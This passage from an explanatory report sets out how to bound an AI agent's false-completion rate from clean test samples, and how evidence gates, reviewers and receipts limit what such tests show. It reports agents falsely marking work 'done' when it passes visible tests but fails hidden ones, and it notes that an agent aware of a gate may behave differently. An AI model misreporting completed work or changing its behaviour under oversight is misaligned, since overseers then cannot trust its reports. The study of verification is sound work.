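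The number of attempts belongs in the claim because the same clean record can support very different limits. In *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints*, Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues (2026) give the example of an agent that fails all ten tests at each of the four stages of a dangerous task. If every failure in deployment sends the agent back to the start, this record supports a claim, at 97.5% confidence, that the chance of completing the task stays below 1% for up to 169 attempts. If the agent keeps its progress after a failure, the record supports that claim for only 10 attempts. The tests can't show which rule applies in deployment. A pipeline that keeps accepted steps and retries only rejected ones resembles the second case, because an error that has passed one gate doesn't have to pass it again.

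### How many clean cases a target needs

Testers can work backwards from the claim they want to make. The zero-count formula derived earlier gives the first column of the table, and the exact binomial bound gives the others. All figures are for 95% confidence and independent cases.

| Claimed rate | No failures | One failure | Two failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 5% | 59 | 93 | 124 |
| Below 1% | 299 | 473 | 628 |
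| Below 0.1% | 2,995 | 4,742 | 6,294 |

The cases must match the rate. A claim about "done" marks needs 299 accepted tasks, while a claim about α needs 299 wrong outputs.

A lower confidence level needs fewer cases. *CORE-RL* (2026), a method for certifying control policies, needs 45 episodes without a failure to support a claim that the failure rate is below 5% at 90% confidence, or 306 episodes if ten of them fail. *ANI-Gamut* (2026), a plan for testing agents that operate computer networks, sets its sample size the same way. Its designers expect to need a few hundred runs per condition to claim that an agent causes damage in under 1% of runs.

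A sample that supports a low rate may still be too small to show an improvement. In *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, Kaur (2026) compares harm rates of 0.1% and 0.05%. A test of 520 prompts would find no harm 59% of the time at the higher rate and 77% at the lower one, so finding none hardly distinguishes them. An operator who finds no false completions before or after an upgrade therefore can't say that the upgrade halved the false completion rate.

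### Two published zeros

Huang and colleagues report that *Proof-or-Stop*, their evidence gate for coding agents, passed all 10 test scenarios with no false "done". The scenarios are mechanism tests, so they show that the gate behaved correctly in those situations but can't be used to estimate a false completion rate. Even if they were random draws from real work, the result would allow a rate of up to 26%.

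Huang and colleagues did find failures in their larger experiment. In runs with injected faults, they counted how often the work passed the visible tests but failed the hidden ones. This happened in 31 of 1,800 runs when the agent worked in a simple loop with a compute budget, in 14 of 1,800 when the loop included a reviewer, and in 2 of 1,800 when the work couldn't advance without passing the review.

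Two failures in 1,800 runs is a rate of 0.11%, with an upper confidence bound of 0.35% if the runs are independent. This is good evidence that an enforced review helps, and it is more useful than zero failures in ten. However, the rate is a share of all runs with injected faults, not of the runs marked "done".

Huang and colleagues state that their evaluation covers one model family, 24 tasks in the larger experiment and a self-hosted corpus, which comes from using the system to develop itself. In that corpus, the team resolved 94.8% of 1,007 review findings. This rate covers only the problems reviewers noticed, so it can't show how many they missed.

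In *Verify-Gated Completion*, Nguyen and Tran report no false successes in a much larger sample of 1,526 cases that a checker judged safe to proceed. Taken at face value, this gives an upper bound of 0.2% on the false-success rate.

However, the checker ran alongside the gate in an advisory role and couldn't block anything. Only two of the 2,044 cases in its pool were truly blocked, so a checker that passed everything would have been wrong on 0.1% of them. Only those two cases can be used to estimate α, and rejecting both is compatible with an α of up to 78%. The checker also wrongly flagged 516 other cases as blocked or risky. Nguyen and Tran had no stronger external reference for any of these outcomes.

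The evidence about the gate comes from a separate set of 1,801 events. Of these, 1,784 were synthetic or otherwise not from production, and 1,762 came from a single burst of reporting. The gate passed 99.5% of the events with a recorded outcome, but without a reference check, this rate doesn't measure how many passes were correct. The gate passed nine of the 17 production events and blocked the other eight. All four production tasks recorded as completed had gone through the gate, but four cases are too few to rule out that as many as half of completed tasks bypass it.

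Nguyen and Tran include a table of the claims they do and don't make, which separates success among verification events from success on whole tasks. They rule out conclusions about production reliability or any advantage over a system without a gate, and they keep the checker advisory because it flags too much. Quoting the zero without these limits overstates their claim.

### What a receipt establishes

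Evidence gates often produce receipts, records that tie the result of a check to an exact version of the work. Each receipt contains a digest, a short fingerprint calculated from the files, so a changed file no longer matches. The design in *From Agent Output to Authorized Transition* (2026) also records the policy in force, the evidence the gate accepted or rejected, any exceptions and how independent the verifier was.

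A receipt can show that a named check ran on specific files and passed, and it can also reveal tampering. Huang and colleagues signed receipts with a locally held key and detected all 18 kinds of tampering they tried. However, someone who controls the key could presumably sign a false record.

However, a receipt, like the log in *Bounded Loops*, can't show that the pass was correct. *When May an Agent Stop?* (2026) ties each value in an agent's answer to the tool response it came from, and describes the result as certifying support in the record, "not external truth". If the shop's database lists the wrong customer, a receipt can still accurately link the refund to that entry.

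Individual receipts also can't show whether the operator left out unfavourable runs. *ClaimReceipt* (2026) addresses this by having the evaluator commit to a set of runs, so that a missing run is visible. In a test on 30 transactions, the method distinguished complete evidence from cases where the final record was missing or the evaluator couldn't open private data. When the evidence is incomplete, the right verdict may be that it supports no conclusion.

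A system that requires strict receipts can reach zero false completions by blocking every task. In *LoopSkill*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026) built a system that advances a coding task only if the identities of the task, files, report and review all match. They compared it with simpler set-ups on 20 tasks from SWE-bench Lite, allowing 30 minutes per run. They then used hidden tests to judge the patches, whether or not the system had accepted them.

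| Set-up | Correct patches | Runs that LoopSkill finalised |
|---|---|---|
| Coding agent alone | 14 of 20 | does not apply |
| Coding agent and reviewer | 11 of 19 | does not apply |
| LoopSkill | 7 of 19 | 0 of 19 |

LoopSkill recorded no false completions because it recorded no completions, and it withheld seven correct patches. In eight of the 19 runs, the process failed because of the format or identity of the files and reports, for example when a report referred to the changes in the wrong way. The researchers recommend that software, rather than the model, fill in such details. They also say they can't calculate a false accept rate from their results because they don't know how many invalid requests the system faced. A claim that left out the stalls and false rejects would hide the experiment's main result.

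### What can make the true rate higher than the bound

The sample sizes in the table assume independent cases, but test cases often come in groups, such as several attempts at one task or many tasks from one customer. *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (2026) gives the standard adjustment, called the design effect. With B cases in each group and a correlation of ρ between cases in the same group, the tester divides the number of cases by

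1 + ρ(B − 1).

With 25 cases per group and a ρ of 0.1, the design effect is 3.4. A clean sample of 299 cases is equivalent to about 88 independent cases, so the bound rises from 1% to 3.4%. Restoring the 1% bound would take about 1,020 cases. The 1,800 runs in Huang and colleagues' comparison come from at most 24 tasks, an average of at least 75 runs per task. If ρ were 0.05, those 1,800 runs would be equivalent to fewer than 400 independent runs.

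ρ can't be estimated from a sample with no failures, because every result is the same. The tester has to take ρ from earlier data that includes failures or, more cautiously, count each group as one case. *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations* (2025) separates differences between tasks from an agent's inconsistency on the same task. Running 15 tasks 20 times each measures that inconsistency well, but still covers only 15 tasks.

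Testers can also make a bound too low by looking at the results before deciding when to stop. Suppose a tester plans to check 299 cases, extends the test to 473 after one failure, and extends it again to 628 after a second. Each sample size would be correct if it were fixed in advance. But if the true rate is exactly 1%, the tester will wrongly claim "below 1%" about 9% of the time instead of 5%.

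More frequent checks make false conclusions more likely. *Rank Confidence Sequences* (2026) simulated a comparison of six equally good models, checking the ranking 200 times as results came in. Methods designed for a single check, with a nominal error rate of 5%, gave a wrong ranking in 30% to 51% of runs. A method designed for repeated checks did so in 1.6%.

The simplest remedy is to fix the sample size and the permitted number of failures in advance. To stop early, a tester can use a method like the one in *Agent Behavioral Contracts II* (2026), which issues a certificate only when an evidence score reaches a set threshold. The error limit then holds whenever the tester stops, by the same kind of argument that supports the evidence rule for checking a model's claims described earlier. If a study stops early without such a method, its authors should say so. The LoopSkill researchers planned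 140 runs but cut the study to 60 after seeing interim results, so they call it exploratory and present their intervals as descriptive.

Errors in the reference check are harder to overcome because a larger sample doesn't remove them. Suppose 0.5% of accepted refunds go to the wrong customer, and the reviewers' records don't show who received the money. Auditors could check 2,995 refunds, find nothing wrong, and report a rate below 0.1%. Doubling the sample would halve that bound, but the true rate would still be 0.5%. An honest claim about the true rate can't go below the share of accepted tasks with faults that the reference check can't detect.

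A second review of the refunds that the first reviewers rejected can clear any that were correct, but it won't find the faults they missed unless it also covers some of the refunds they passed.

A tester who knows the reference's error rates can build them into the claim. Feng, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Noisy but Valid*, do this for a model judge that looks for failures in a large sample. Let t be the share of wrong outputs that the judge flags and f the share of correct outputs that it flags. If the true failure rate is x, the judge flags a share

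f + (t − f)x

of all outputs. This is the formula for the reported completion rate, rewritten for failures. For a limit of 1%, with t at 90% and f at 2%, the expected share is 2.88%. The tester can claim a rate below 1% only if the judge flags clearly less than that.

How much less depends mainly on the human labels used to estimate t and f. Suppose the judge reviews 10,000 outputs, and people have labelled 100 wrong outputs and 1,000 correct ones to measure its errors. Feng and colleagues' formula then sets the cut-off at 2.1%. With only 100 correct outputs labelled, the cut-off falls to 0.6%. Even a perfect pipeline would almost certainly fail that test, because the judge flags 2% of correct work. The method also needs accurate human labels, so it can't correct for mistakes that the labellers and the judge both make.

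### Three ways to word the result

The same pipeline might support any of these sentences, but they make different claims.

| Wording | Model sentence |
|---|---|
| Zero observed in n | "Two reviewers found no wrong refunds in a random sample of 300 that the October version of our pipeline had marked done." |
| Below x% at 95% confidence | "At 95% confidence, fewer than 1% of the refunds that our pipeline marked done in October were wrong, assuming that our reviewers recognise every wrong refund." |
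| Impossible under stated assumptions | "Our pipeline cannot mark a wrong refund as done if every check passes only when its condition is true, no refund can bypass the checks, and the conditions together guarantee a correct refund." |

"Zero observed" is the safest wording because it only reports what happened. The sample size should appear beside it, since readers may otherwise take zero to mean "never" and can't distinguish zero in ten from zero in 3,000.

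"Below 1%" is more useful to someone deciding whether to rely on the pipeline, but it depends on random sampling, independent cases and a sound reference. The 95% confidence level describes the method. If the true rate of false completion were 1% or more, a sample of 300 would contain no false completions less than 5% of the time. This doesn't mean there is a 95% chance that the rate is below 1%, because that chance would also depend on what the reader believed beforehand.

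"Impossible" is appropriate for a theorem such as the one in *Goal-Autopilot*, provided the assumptions appear in the same sentence. No number of clean cases can justify the word, because the upper bound on the false-completion rate never reaches zero. If the assumptions include perfect checks, the developer should also report how often the checks failed in testing, because without that figure an operator learns less from "impossible" than from "below 1%".

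A developer who has tested a gate only on seeded faults should make a narrower claim, such as "the gate rejected all 299 faults of the kinds listed". The claim has to name the kinds because the false-accept rate can change with the kind of fault. The gates that had no false accepts in 209 had a rate of 23.3% on a new family of faults.

### When to measure again

A bound applies only to the pipeline that the tester measured and the kinds of task they sampled. The operator should measure again after changing the agent's model, prompt or tools, the verifier or its specification, or the number of attempts, and when the pipeline takes on a new kind of customer or task. This includes switching to a stronger agent, because its wrong work may pass the verifier more often.

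Some changes happen without the operator's knowledge. Zhao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *AGENT-RISK*, warn that old logs stop being representative if a provider changes a model without renaming it, or if a tool or the software that runs the model changes. If operators don't know everything a result depends on, *From Agent Output to Authorized Transition* treats this as a reason to recheck more for higher-risk work, not as evidence that nothing has changed. A small random audit every week can catch such changes months before a single large yearly audit would.

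An operator can still learn some things about a new gate from old logs. If the gate only stops runs earlier, the operator can replay the recorded steps and see where it would have stopped them. The log must also show when any harm occurred, so the operator can tell whether the stop would have prevented it. But if the gate refuses a step and lets the agent try again, the log doesn't show what the agent would have done next.

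AGENT-RISK tested two such retry gates on an agent working in a command-line sandbox. A log of 7,200 runs wasn't enough to decide whether either gate was acceptable. Restarting only the runs that each gate would have blocked, from saved copies of the sandbox, took half as many calls to the agent as a live test and led to the same decisions. Operators who save such copies in advance can therefore retest a gate with fewer calls. This method assumes that the agent doesn't know about the new gate, because an agent that does may behave differently before the gate acts.

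Adding another required check is a partial exception. If the agent's outputs stay the same, the new check can't raise α, so the old upper bound on α still holds. But the operator has to remeasure β and the share of wrong "done" marks.

After any other change, the count of clean cases restarts from zero. If the shop updates its agent every month and audits 100 accepted refunds each time, a clean audit supports a claim of "below 3%" for that version. Combining three clean months to claim "below 1%" assumes that the three versions have the same error rate, and anyone making that claim should state the assumption. A repair also restarts the count, which can't include the cases that exposed the fault.
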